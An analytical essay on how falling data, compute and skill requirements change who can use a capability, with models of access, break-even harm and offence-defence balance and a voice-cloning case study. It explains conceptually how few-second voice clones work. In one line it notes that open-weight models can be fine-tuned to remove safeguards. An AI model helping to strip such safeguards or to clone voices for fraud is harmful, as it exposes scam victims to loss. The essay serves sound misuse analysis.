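# How lowering a capability's data, compute and skill requirements shifts the balance between legitimate and malicious use

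## What it means for a capability to need less data, compute or skill

Capabilities tend to become easier to reproduce once somebody has shown that they are possible, as happened with synthetic speech. In 2017 Apple described how it built the voices of Siri, its phone assistant. It recorded 10 to 20 hours of speech from a professional performer in a studio, cut the recordings into one to two million fragments about half a speech sound long, and used software to join them into new sentences. For one new American voice, it considered hundreds of candidates and recorded over 20 hours of speech. Today a clip of about three seconds can be enough. *Speech Recognition Model Improves Text-to-Speech Synthesis using Fine-Grained Reward* (2025) describes how a trained model can take a short recording of any speaker, including one absent from its training data, and read a given text in the same voice.

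The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, which wanted a polished product voice that would run on a 2017 phone, while a clone only has to resemble somebody. But requirements have really fallen, and this helps people with very different purposes. Since 2023, Apple has offered Personal Voice, a tool that replicates a user's voice, to people who may lose their speech to illnesses such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The same progress helps a scammer who wants to phone a stranger's parents in the stranger's voice. When a capability needs less data, computing or training, do the people who misuse it gain more, or do the people who use it legitimately and defend against its misuse?

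### What a person has to bring

An input requirement is the data, compute or skill a person must have to get a given result from a technology. Data means examples, such as recordings, photographs or text. Compute means processing, which a person gets by buying hardware, renting it or waiting longer for a result. Skill means what someone has learned to do, whether through a degree or years of practice. The three requirements often fall together. For example, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone and was released with the code to run and train it. Its users don't need a recording studio or a data centre, and much of the engineering is already done.

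One input can also replace another. The most important case is pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which a developer trains it on a very large general collection of data. This reduces how much data a user needs to supply. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured the saving by comparing language models trained only on Python code with models trained first on ordinary English text and then on Python. With English pretraining, a model with 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Without it, the model would have needed about a thousand times as much Python, or some 300 million characters, to do equally well.

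The saving is proportionally largest for people with little data. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula T = k × D^0.18 × N^0.38, where T is the amount of data that pretraining replaces, D is the amount of data the user has, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. If D grows tenfold, T grows only by about half, so the multiplier T/D drops to around 15 percent of its previous value. They fine-tuned only on Python, but *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a compatible result for image tasks, where the amount of pretraining data affected results most and the amount of task-specific data had a comparatively modest effect.

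Compute can replace data too, within limits. A developer who has run out of fresh text can train on the same text again, or on paraphrases of it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated how much this recycled text helps models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The benefit levelled off until further recycling added almost nothing, and in larger models it levelled off sooner and at a lower level. Developers still have reason to recycle text, because available compute grows far faster than available data (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025).

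An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps on its own, can now supply part of the skill needed to write a program, because the user only has to state a goal. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have since moved well past that. People can also buy tools that draw on someone else's skill. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on the same report, mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers.

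In all of these cases, the last person in the chain has to supply less of the data, compute or skill, and for misuse that person's share is what matters. The total required has not necessarily fallen, because somebody still gathered the English text, paid for the pretraining and wrote the attack tool. Even when the last person's share falls, a drop in one requirement may change little if another input remains the bottleneck, meaning the one that still stops a person who has met all the others.

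### Few examples, further training and downloadable models

Few-shot learning means working from a handful of examples instead of a large dataset. *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) applied it to moving images of a particular person's face. Earlier systems needed a video several minutes long or a large set of photographs, plus hours of training on a graphics processor, for every new person. Zakharov and colleagues first trained their system at length on videos of many speakers, repeatedly having it reconstruct a face from eight other frames. It could then produce a new person's face from a few pictures.

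The last step was fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small dataset to change its behaviour. With 32 pictures, it took about four and a half minutes on one processor. The researchers then showed people three pictures of the same person, one of which was fake, and asked them to find the fake. Guessing would succeed 33 percent of the time. Viewers found the fake 46 percent of the time when the system had worked from one picture, 39 percent when it had eight, and 33 percent when it had 32. The test used small still images, and the head movements came from video of the same person. Using another person's movements still produced a noticeable mismatch.

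Fine-tuning can add whole abilities as well as likenesses. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes turning a general video-and-sound model into a voice cloner by adding one layer and doing a comparatively short period of further training. The resulting model beat five strong cloning systems on automated measures of similarity to the target speaker. Other cloning systems can copy a new voice from a short clip supplied at the time of use, with no further training or change to the model's parameters. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) uses the standard term for this, zero-shot cloning.

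Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds it. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can apply safeguards against misuse, such as refusing requests, checking identities and watching for abuse. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, credits such models with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools. It also warns that they come with "no undo button", since people can fine-tune them to get around the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and links them to many misuse incidents.

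Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. This is separate from how much data, compute or skill a capability needs. Even a perfect answer to a dangerous question gives no uplift to someone who would have found it in a library. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out uplift is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a measured gain.

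### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, give a simple model of what happens when a technology needs less data. Let f(d) be the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d. They assume that more data always improves performance, with diminishing returns past some point. After a gain in efficiency, d is as useful as a larger amount g(d) was before, so performance rises to f(g(d)).

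The function g can take different forms. Pretraining on other people's data resembles adding a fixed amount c to one's own data, g(d) = d + c, so even someone with no data reaches f(c). Using better sensors or better-chosen examples is more like multiplying one's data, g(d) = a × d, with a greater than 1.

In this model, when requirements fall, more people can reach a given level of performance (the access effect). Because g is continuous and g(d) > d, there is some d′ < d for which g(d′) ≥ d. More data always improves performance, so f(g(d′)) ≥ f(d), and someone with d′ can now match the performance that used to require d. People with the same inputs as before also get better results (the performance effect), since g(d) > d implies f(g(d)) > f(d).

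As a hypothetical example, suppose that a voice model given d minutes of recordings produces a convincing sentence with probability f(d) = d/(d + 10), and that an improvement then makes each minute as useful as ten were before.

| Recordings the user has | Convincing sentences before | Convincing sentences after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 91% |
| 90 minutes | 90% | 99% |

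A 50 percent success rate used to take ten minutes of recordings and now takes one, which is the access effect. The performance effect is the gain along each row. Tucker and colleagues caution against dismissing small gains near the ceiling, such as the bottom row's 9 points against 41 for the others. A system that succeeds with probability p will on average succeed p/(1 − p) times before its first failure. That run grows tenfold for both users, from 9 sentences to 90 with 90 minutes of recordings and from a tenth of a sentence to one with one minute. A company that answers thousands of calls cares about long runs without error, while a swindler may need only one good call.

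Zakharov and colleagues' results are a rough real example of both effects. When they trained their method on a smaller video collection, viewers spotted the fake 61 percent of the time, even when it was made from 32 pictures of the target. With a collection about ten times larger, viewers spotted the fake 33 percent of the time when it was made from 32 pictures and 46 percent when it was made from one. A single picture therefore produced a better fake than 32 had with the smaller collection. The comparison is loose because the two collections also differed in resolution and frame rate.

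The assumption that g(d) always exceeds d sometimes fails. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python data was abundant, small models pretrained on English did worse than those trained on Python alone. People with plenty of data may gain nothing from pretraining, though they can always skip it.

Tucker and colleagues apply their model to deepfakes, fabricated footage of real people, and argue that the risk from them comes from high data efficiency. They write that deepfakes would be much less disruptive if they took thousands of hours of video than if they took as few as 32 frames, as with the system Zakharov and colleagues built. The thousands of hours are hypothetical, since earlier systems needed only minutes. The argument still holds, because the risk depends on how many people have left enough material behind. Almost nobody has thousands of hours of footage in circulation, but plenty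 of people have a few minutes, and nearly everyone with a phone has 32 pictures.

They do not conclude that misuse must grow on balance. Many attacks have defences, and greater efficiency makes defensive tools stronger and more widely available. An attacker can use software that finds security flaws to break into a program, but the program's maker can run the same software before release and fix the flaws. The net effect therefore depends on how easy it is to attack compared with defending (the offence-defence balance), how many people adopt the defences, and whose abilities grow faster as efficiency improves. Their model covers only data, though much the same reasoning extends to compute.

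### Two expectations

Some expect wider access to help mainly people whom the old requirements kept out for good reason. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but lacks the discipline or skill, and who then gains the abilities of a PhD virologist. The difficulty of virology has been a practical barrier, an expense or effort that keeps some misusers out although nobody imposed it for that purpose. Trained virologists already have the skill, so lowering the barrier helps them much less than it helps the loner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that biology worries him more than any other field because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defence.

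Amodei considers the best objection to be that disturbed individuals may not actually use models that could in principle help them. They behave erratically, and even with expert help they may fail to carry out a plan that takes months of steady work. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that serious attempts are rare and usually inept, but replies that a few incidents account for most of the damage. A long period without incidents is then weak evidence of safety, since the first successful attempt could be a catastrophe.

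The other expectation is based on the new users, most of whom have ordinary purposes. The old requirements kept out patients, small firms and scholars as well as criminals. Tucker and colleagues mention translating ancient languages, for which a limited number of fragments survive, and medical problems where each data point requires an expensive test. Zakharov and colleagues had videoconferencing, games and film effects in mind. On this view, defenders also gain, because whatever makes an attack easier to produce also makes it easier to study and to test defenses against.

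Defences against misuse protect people only once they are adopted. A published detector of cloned voices doesn't help a pensioner with a landline until a phone company or bank installs it, whereas a scammer can start cloning voices the same day. Even if honest new users outnumber criminals, the balance also depends on how much harm each criminal can do. One new criminal for every thousand honest users is far more dangerous when the capability is making pathogens than when it is cloning voices.

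## When a lower requirement helps attackers more than legitimate users

Whether a fall in requirements does more harm than good depends on how many people of each kind it lets in and on what each of them does. Suppose that ΔL more legitimate users and ΔM more malicious users can now use a capability. Each new legitimate user gains a benefit b and each new malicious user does harm h, both in the same unit, such as money. The total benefit is b × ΔL and the total harm is h × ΔM, so the change does net harm when h × ΔM > b × ΔL, or equivalently when

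h/b > ΔL/ΔM.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. If there is one new criminal for every thousand new honest users, the ratio is 1,000, so the average new criminal would have to do over a thousand times as much harm as the average new honest user gains for the net effect to be harmful. Both h and ΔM are hard to estimate for a real capability, but the rule shows which quantities matter.

### A worked example

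Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice-cloning tool used to need 30 minutes of clear audio and now needs ten seconds. 10,000 people want it for legitimate purposes, mostly to clone their own voices, and 100 fraudsters want to clone the voices of strangers. Most legitimate users can record themselves for half an hour, so 90 percent met the old requirement and 99 percent meet the new one. Fraudsters depend on whatever audio of their targets is public. Only 2 percent could find 30 minutes of it, but 80 percent can find ten seconds.

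| | Able before | Able now | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 9,000 | 9,900 | 900 |
| Fraudsters | 2 | 80 | 78 |

The improvement breaks even if the average new fraudster does about 11.5 times (900/78) as much harm as the average new legitimate user gains. If the average new fraudster does 20 times as much, the improvement does net harm, even though it helps more than eleven legitimate users for every fraudster.

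Fraudsters gained less than legitimate users in absolute terms but more in relative terms. The number of able fraudsters grew fortyfold while the number of able legitimate users grew by a tenth, and the malicious share of users rose from 0.02 percent to 0.8 percent. The fraudsters' growth rate is so high mainly because there were only two of them at first. If their number had instead risen from one to 79, it would have grown 79-fold, but the increase would still be 78 and the break-even ratio would be exactly the same. The malicious share can help a bank estimate how likely it is that a caller with a cloned voice is a fraudster. If everyone makes equally many calls, that chance is now 36 times as high.

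The old requirement might instead have excluded more of the legitimate users, perhaps because many of them have already lost their speech and have only a few short recordings. If only 40 percent of them could supply 30 minutes of audio, lowering the requirement would help 5,900 of them instead of 900, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 76. Growth among fraudsters would be fortyfold in both cases, so anyone who studied only the fraudsters would miss that the improvement is over six times easier to justify in the second case.

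A defence can also change the result. A detector of cloned voices would have to stop 78 of the 80 able fraudsters, or 97.5 percent, to bring their number back down to two. One that stops half still leaves 38 more than before, though it roughly doubles the break-even ratio, to 24. Real detectors may fall well short of 97.5 percent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide flaws in the software fixes they offer to overworked maintainers. Automated defences caught about 62 percent of these attacks, and attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending. A voice detector with that success rate would leave about 30 able fraudsters. But society can come out ahead without getting back to two, because it also keeps the 900 new legitimate users.

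### Barriers that nobody designed

The need for 30 minutes of audio kept out 98 fraudsters, although nobody had imposed it for that purpose. In legal theory, *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) calls this kind of barrier a "latent structural constraint", meaning a cost that arises from the state of technology and makes some conduct too difficult to become widespread. It differs from a fence, which someone builds in order to keep people out.

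One of Surden's examples is court records, which can contain Social Security numbers and financial details. When these records existed only on paper, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Searchable online records removed most of that work. If a legislature had repealed a privacy law with the same effect, everyone would have understood that people had lost a right. But this protection came from the tedium of searching, so it could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

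Practical barriers are also imprecise. The audio requirement excluded 1,000 legitimate users along with the 98 fraudsters, and two fraudsters still got through. Surden suggests that when such a barrier fails, lawmakers can replace it with a rule that prohibits only the harmful conduct.

There is good evidence that a small inconvenience can stop many criminals. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, studied the effect of West Germany's motorcycle helmet law on theft. The law took effect in 1976 without penalties, and motorcycle thefts did not fall. In 1980 the government introduced on-the-spot fines. By 1986 thefts per registered motorcycle had dropped by more than 60 percent, while all other forms of theft together rose by 21 percent. The government wanted to prevent head injuries, but an opportunistic thief now had to have a helmet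 with him or risk standing out.

Mayhew and colleagues did not expect the fines to stop professionals, who could bring a helmet. They infer from the size of the drop that most thieves may have been joyriders or people who wanted a ride home. The study compares one country before and after a change, so other causes are possible, but motorcycle thefts also fell in London and the Netherlands when they introduced helmet laws. A practical barrier that is very easy to overcome can therefore still prevent most cases of a crime if most of the people who commit it don't plan ahead.

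### Who can use new knowledge

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The decision started an argument about whether publishing AI research helps people who misuse it more than people who defend against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this question into factors. They also apply to falling requirements in general, since publishing a discovery saves others the skill and expense of making it themselves.

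An attacker gains little from the publication of knowledge they would have discovered independently or heard from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the excuse that another researcher would soon have published the same thing. Every researcher could use it, so researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They should also consider less capable attackers. Many would-be propagandists cannot build their own text generator, even if a government's propagandists can.

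To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Which attackers benefit depends partly on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea is most useful to skilled people who could not quite have reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people, and a model's trained weights help people who cannot pay for the training. Even defensive research can help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works may find it easier to evade.

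The knowledge most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have found it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". In the voice-cloning example, two fraudsters were above the zone, 78 are inside it and 20 remain below it. In the break-even rule, ΔM is the number of attackers in the zone, and ΔL is the number of legitimate users in theirs.

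The zone is wider when knowledge is harder to discover or easier to apply. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery (the "Einstein case"), the zone includes almost everyone able to apply it. If applying the knowledge takes very little skill, the zone also includes people with almost no expertise, such as attackers who run someone else's finished code. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for such attackers. Knowledge that is both very hard to discover and very easy to apply would put nearly everybody in the zone. A powerful open-weight model comes close to this, since few people could train it and a great many can run it.

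The same two factors matter for defenders, as does the number of people who will work on a solution. But an effective defence must also exist. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

The last factor is how difficult the defence is to distribute. A software company can send a fix to its users over the internet, often automatically. In contrast, a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003 that let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out the key to every door. The researcher knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except abandoning master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand around the world.

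Shevlane and Dafoe think that many AI misuses are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit social habits. They mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Recognising people by voice is useful, and no software update can make people stop doing it. Automatic detection might require monitoring calls and a lot of computing, and it would sometimes flag real conversations. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) write in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that defence also tends to need more cooperation than attack. An attacker can exploit a single existing weakness, while defenders may have to integrate protection across many systems.

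Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publication in computer security. They deliberately exclude benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth. The break-even rule includes those benefits, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders can still be worthwhile.

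### When both sides get better tools

So far the defence has been either absent or fixed. But cheaper tools are usually available to both sides, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the result can depend on how good the tools already are. In their model of cyberattacks, a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. Any given flaw escapes the defenders with probability (N − D)/N, so the number of usable flaws that the attacker can expect is

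S = A × (N − D)/N,

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. If both sides find the same number x, this becomes x(N − x)/N. For a program with 100 flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find few of a system's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so a better tool mostly helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defenders, because they have already fixed more of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and treat an improvement in tools as if both sides had invested more. In a system with 100 flaws, doubling what each side finds from 10 to 20 gives the attacker seven more usable flaws, while doubling it from 45 to 90 leaves the attacker with about 16 fewer.

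Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, defenders must be able to hold any weak point they fully cover. Second, with enough investment, they must be able to cover every weak point. Third, at some lower level of investment, there must be gaps that an attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack must fail if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at even one. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because defenders cannot fill the sky around a ship with interceptors without them getting in each other's way. If both sides keep adding missiles, the attacker therefore keeps gaining.

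Unfortunately, they left phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing information) and attacks with pathogens to future work, though these are among the cases where falling requirements cause the most concern. Attackers with cloned voices can target anyone who might answer a phone. Defenders would have to protect nearly all of these people to reach the favourable end of the curve, and I see no reason to assume that better cloning tools would lead to that protection.

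The software model is also simplified. Programmers keep introducing new flaws, so defenders have to find old ones faster than new ones appear. Automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders by leaving fewer open for the attacker to find. The adoption of new defences matters at least as much. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this idea to organisations that are slow to adopt them. In the software model, if a defender still finds only 10 flaws while the attacker improves from finding 10 to finding 50, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 45, and the balance never shifts back towards the defender.

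Evidence on whether attackers or defenders are ahead varies by field and by test. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents attacking and defending computer systems in live contests. When defenders got credit only for defences that kept the service running, their success did not differ by a statistically significant amount from the attackers' success at breaking in. The attackers had only 15 minutes, too little to complete longer attacks reliably, whereas real attackers can take weeks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

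### Restricting a capability on purpose

If a practical barrier disappears and defences are weak, a developer or government may want to replace it with a deliberate one. Nearly every such measure also hinders legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They assess a measure by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio is how much the measure reduces misuse divided by how much it reduces use. (Their verbal definition inverts this ratio, but their equation puts misuse on top, as their argument requires.) If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

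Suppose the voice-cloning company adds an identity check that stops 90 percent of the 80 able fraudsters but also drives away 5 percent of the 9,900 legitimate users. The Value Ratio is 80h/(9,900b) and the Targetedness Ratio is 90/5, or 18. Their product exceeds 1 when h/b is above 6.9. Dividing the 495 legitimate users lost by the 72 fraudsters stopped gives the same figure.

A less precise check would be much harder to justify. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier that recognised 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. It was built to detect AI text rather than misuse, but an identity check with those error rates would be worthwhile only if h/b were above 43.

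Restrictions on capabilities tend to be imprecise because the developer often doesn't know what a user intends. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from someone hired to protect it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore often prefer to intervene later, when more facts are available, by limiting the harm or punishing the offender. They think restricting a capability is more likely to be justified when later measures are inadequate, when the potential harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users.

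They favour different responses in two of their cases. AI models for drug discovery can also predict toxic chemicals, and a chemical attack is hard to defend against once it is under way, so they favour restricting access to such predictions, with an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures. Phishing messages tailored to a particular person look much like ordinary marketing emails, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse many legitimate requests. They expect better email screening to do more good than such refusals, though they still see a role for logging suspicious requests.

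Developers can also try to give defenders more access than everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) develops this approach for cybersecurity, while acknowledging that offensive and defensive abilities overlap heavily. The system itself therefore favours neither side, so any advantage for defenders has to come from who gets it and how early.

### Where the break-even rule can mislead

The rule uses an average h, which is easy to underestimate when a few attackers do most of the damage. Let b be 1, and suppose that 77 of the 78 new fraudsters each do harm of 1, while the last one empties a pension fund and does harm of 1,000. The total harm is 1,077 against a benefit of 900, so one person makes the harm exceed the benefit. A survey of typical fraudsters would probably miss that person. For pathogens, almost all the expected harm may come from people too rare to appear in any sample.

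Repeat offending also complicates the comparison, because a fraudster can use the tool every day, whereas someone who clones their own voice before losing it may need to do so only once. If each successful fraud does half as much harm as a legitimate user gains in total, the ratio of harm to benefit exceeds the break-even value of 11.5 when the average new fraudster succeeds for the 24th time. So b and h must cover the same period, and h must include every offence committed during that period.

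Counting only new users also leaves out people who already met the old requirement and may now get better results or save time. If the 9,000 legitimate users who could already clone a voice each gain a tenth of b, the total benefit doubles and the break-even ratio rises to 23. Existing attackers can gain as well. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are more software vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Easier attacks could therefore increase the harm considerably even if nobody new took up hacking.

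Some of the new attackers would have done harm anyway. A fraudster who cannot clone a voice may send fake invoices instead, and then only the difference in harm counts against voice cloning. If 60 of the 78 would otherwise have run an equally damaging scam, the tool adds the harm of 18 fraudsters, and the break-even ratio rises to 50.

Criminologists have long studied how often offenders switch to another crime when one becomes harder. Clarke, one of the three who studied the helmet fines, reasoned that if opportunity causes crime, removing an opportunity should reduce crime, but if it only determines when and where a crime happens, offenders will move elsewhere. Most of the German motorcycle thieves don't seem to have switched. There were about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts in 1986 than in 1980, while car thefts rose by only 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell. Yet when new British cars got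 steering locks in 1971, thieves turned to older cars without them. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that offenders switch when another crime serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort. By that standard, telephone fraudsters have many alternatives and someone who wants to cause a pandemic has very few.

Finally, the people who benefit are often not the people who get hurt, but the rule adds up gains and losses as if they were the same people. The effort of writing used to limit how many stories, letters and court filings people sent. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) describes what happened when AI removed much of that effort. Scientists whose first language isn't English got help with their papers that only better-funded colleagues could afford before. Editors and courts got more text than they could handle, and the science fiction magazine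 *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions for a while. The same tools that help a citizen write to a legislator also let a lobbyist send letters from hundreds of made-up citizens.

The losses can also fall on those least able to prevent them. Corsi and colleagues point out that people with little technical knowledge or a poor internet connection may be unable to use AI to defend themselves. In the rule, a large enough ΔL will outweigh their losses, but it won't compensate them. Other arrangements can, and Anderljung and Hazell cite American credit card law, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. This moves most of the cost of fraud from the customer to the financial institutions, which can act to prevent it and now have a reason to.

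## Voice cloning from a few seconds of audio

Voice cloning has changed in much the same way as the invented tool in the previous section. Researchers have tested how well clones fool listeners, a consumer group has tested how easily strangers can make them, and the FBI has begun to count the losses.

### How a short clip can be enough

*Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides a text-to-speech system into three parts. Text analysis identifies how to pronounce the words. An acoustic model determines how they should sound, including their rhythm, pitch and timbre (the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's). A vocoder then produces the sound wave.

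A system trained on only one person has to learn the language and the voice together. This takes hours of speech, although most of what the system learns, such as how to pronounce "through", has little to do with that person. Developers of cloning systems therefore train on many speakers, so the model learns the language from all of them and only has to learn how a new speaker's voice differs.

To do this, the model must separate what is said from who says it. One common design uses a speaker encoder, a network that turns a clip into a list of a few hundred numbers called an embedding. It works in four steps:

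1. Developers train the encoder to give similar embeddings to two clips of the same person and different embeddings to clips of different people. The same person says different words in each clip, so the encoder learns to ignore the words and keep what is constant about the voice.
2. They train a synthesiser to reproduce recordings of many people from a transcript and an embedding. The transcript already supplies the words, so the synthesiser learns to take the voice from the embedding.
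3. A user supplies a clip of someone new, and the encoder turns it into an embedding.
4. The synthesiser reads any text the user types in the voice that the embedding describes.

The last two steps involve no training. The clip only has to show where the new voice lies among the voices the model was trained on. In Tucker and colleagues' model of data efficiency, the other speakers' recordings are c, the fixed amount of data that every user has without collecting it.

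Researchers usually measure how alike two voices are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b, a·b/(|a||b|). It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, converts speech into a sequence of codes and predicts which codes come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Given three seconds of someone's speech and a new text, it continues by speaking the text in the same voice, because the recordings it was trained on rarely change speaker halfway through. Azzuni and El Saddik note that it also preserves the speaker's emotion.

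Azzuni and El Saddik call cloning "few-shot" only if it involves fine-tuning, on anything from a few seconds to five minutes of audio.

### From hours to seconds

In 2017, Apple described recording 10 to 20 hours of audio for each Siri voice. By 2018, research systems needed only seconds. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to SV2TTS, which used a speaker encoder to imitate a new voice from a few seconds of audio. VALL-E needed three seconds in 2023. OpenAI's Voice Engine, announced in March 2024, needed 15 seconds, and the company limited it to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse.

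The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has hardly changed since 2018, but cloning has become much easier. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) observe that the technical barriers to using speech generators are falling. They also report a sharp increase in voice-related incidents in an OECD database from March 2023, about five years after a few seconds of audio became enough. Press attention affects such counts, but the delay suggests that ready-made tools mattered at least as much as shorter clips.

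A few seconds of audio provide most of a cloned voice's likeness to the real one, though a longer recording still gives a better clone. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish speech system that the company PatientDesk AI built for telephone assistants and narration. The system makes an "instant clone" from 3 to 30 seconds of audio. In a test with four speakers, the clone's similarity to the real voice was 0.56 with five seconds of audio and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. A different person's voice scored 0.20 in one test. A "professional clone", which requires one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of fine-tuning on one processor, scored 0.77, against 0.65 for instant clones in the same comparison.

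### Whether listeners can tell

A clone can fail because it sounds artificial or because it sounds like somebody else. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested for the first kind of failure by playing 50 listeners recordings of 40 real people and clones of their voices. The listeners judged 58 percent of the clones to be human, against 62 percent of the real voices, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers added more obviously artificial voices and tested 50 new listeners, the figures rose to 70 and 72 percent.

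Lavan and colleagues made each clone with a cheap commercial tool, but from about four minutes of audio instead of a few seconds. They also removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made the real people sound less human. But other tests also found that listeners struggle to tell AI voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60 percent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than chance. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems increasingly imitate, and they often mistook real people for AI.

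For someone impersonating a relative, it matters more whether the clone sounds like the right person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The recordings, including those used to make the clones, averaged about 12 seconds.

| What listeners compared with a real recording | Judged to be the same person |
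|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of a different speaker | 26% |

The different speakers shared the original speaker's gender, age group and broad accent. The clone scored 33 points higher than these similar strangers and 10 points lower than the real person. The real person scored only 69 percent because voices vary from one recording to the next, which also makes it easier for listeners to dismiss a clone's flaws as normal variation. Barrington and colleagues, using a different cloning system and different recordings, found that listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker even more often, about 80 percent of the time.

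Neither experiment tested parents answering a call about their own child. In 78 percent of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not recognise the speaker. People are better at matching voices they know, so parents should do better than these listeners, although a scam call, unlike an experiment, doesn't give them time to listen calmly.

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a caller told a mother in California that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. The mother heard what sounded like her daughter having a panic attack. She wired $5,400 to Mexico over the next five hours, but her daughter had been at work the whole time.

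### The recording session as a consent check

Apple could not have recorded somebody in a studio for 20 hours without their cooperation. As long as a good synthetic voice required this much speech, the data requirement worked in practice as a consent check. Anyone can take a clip from social media without the speaker's cooperation, and the speaker may never find out.

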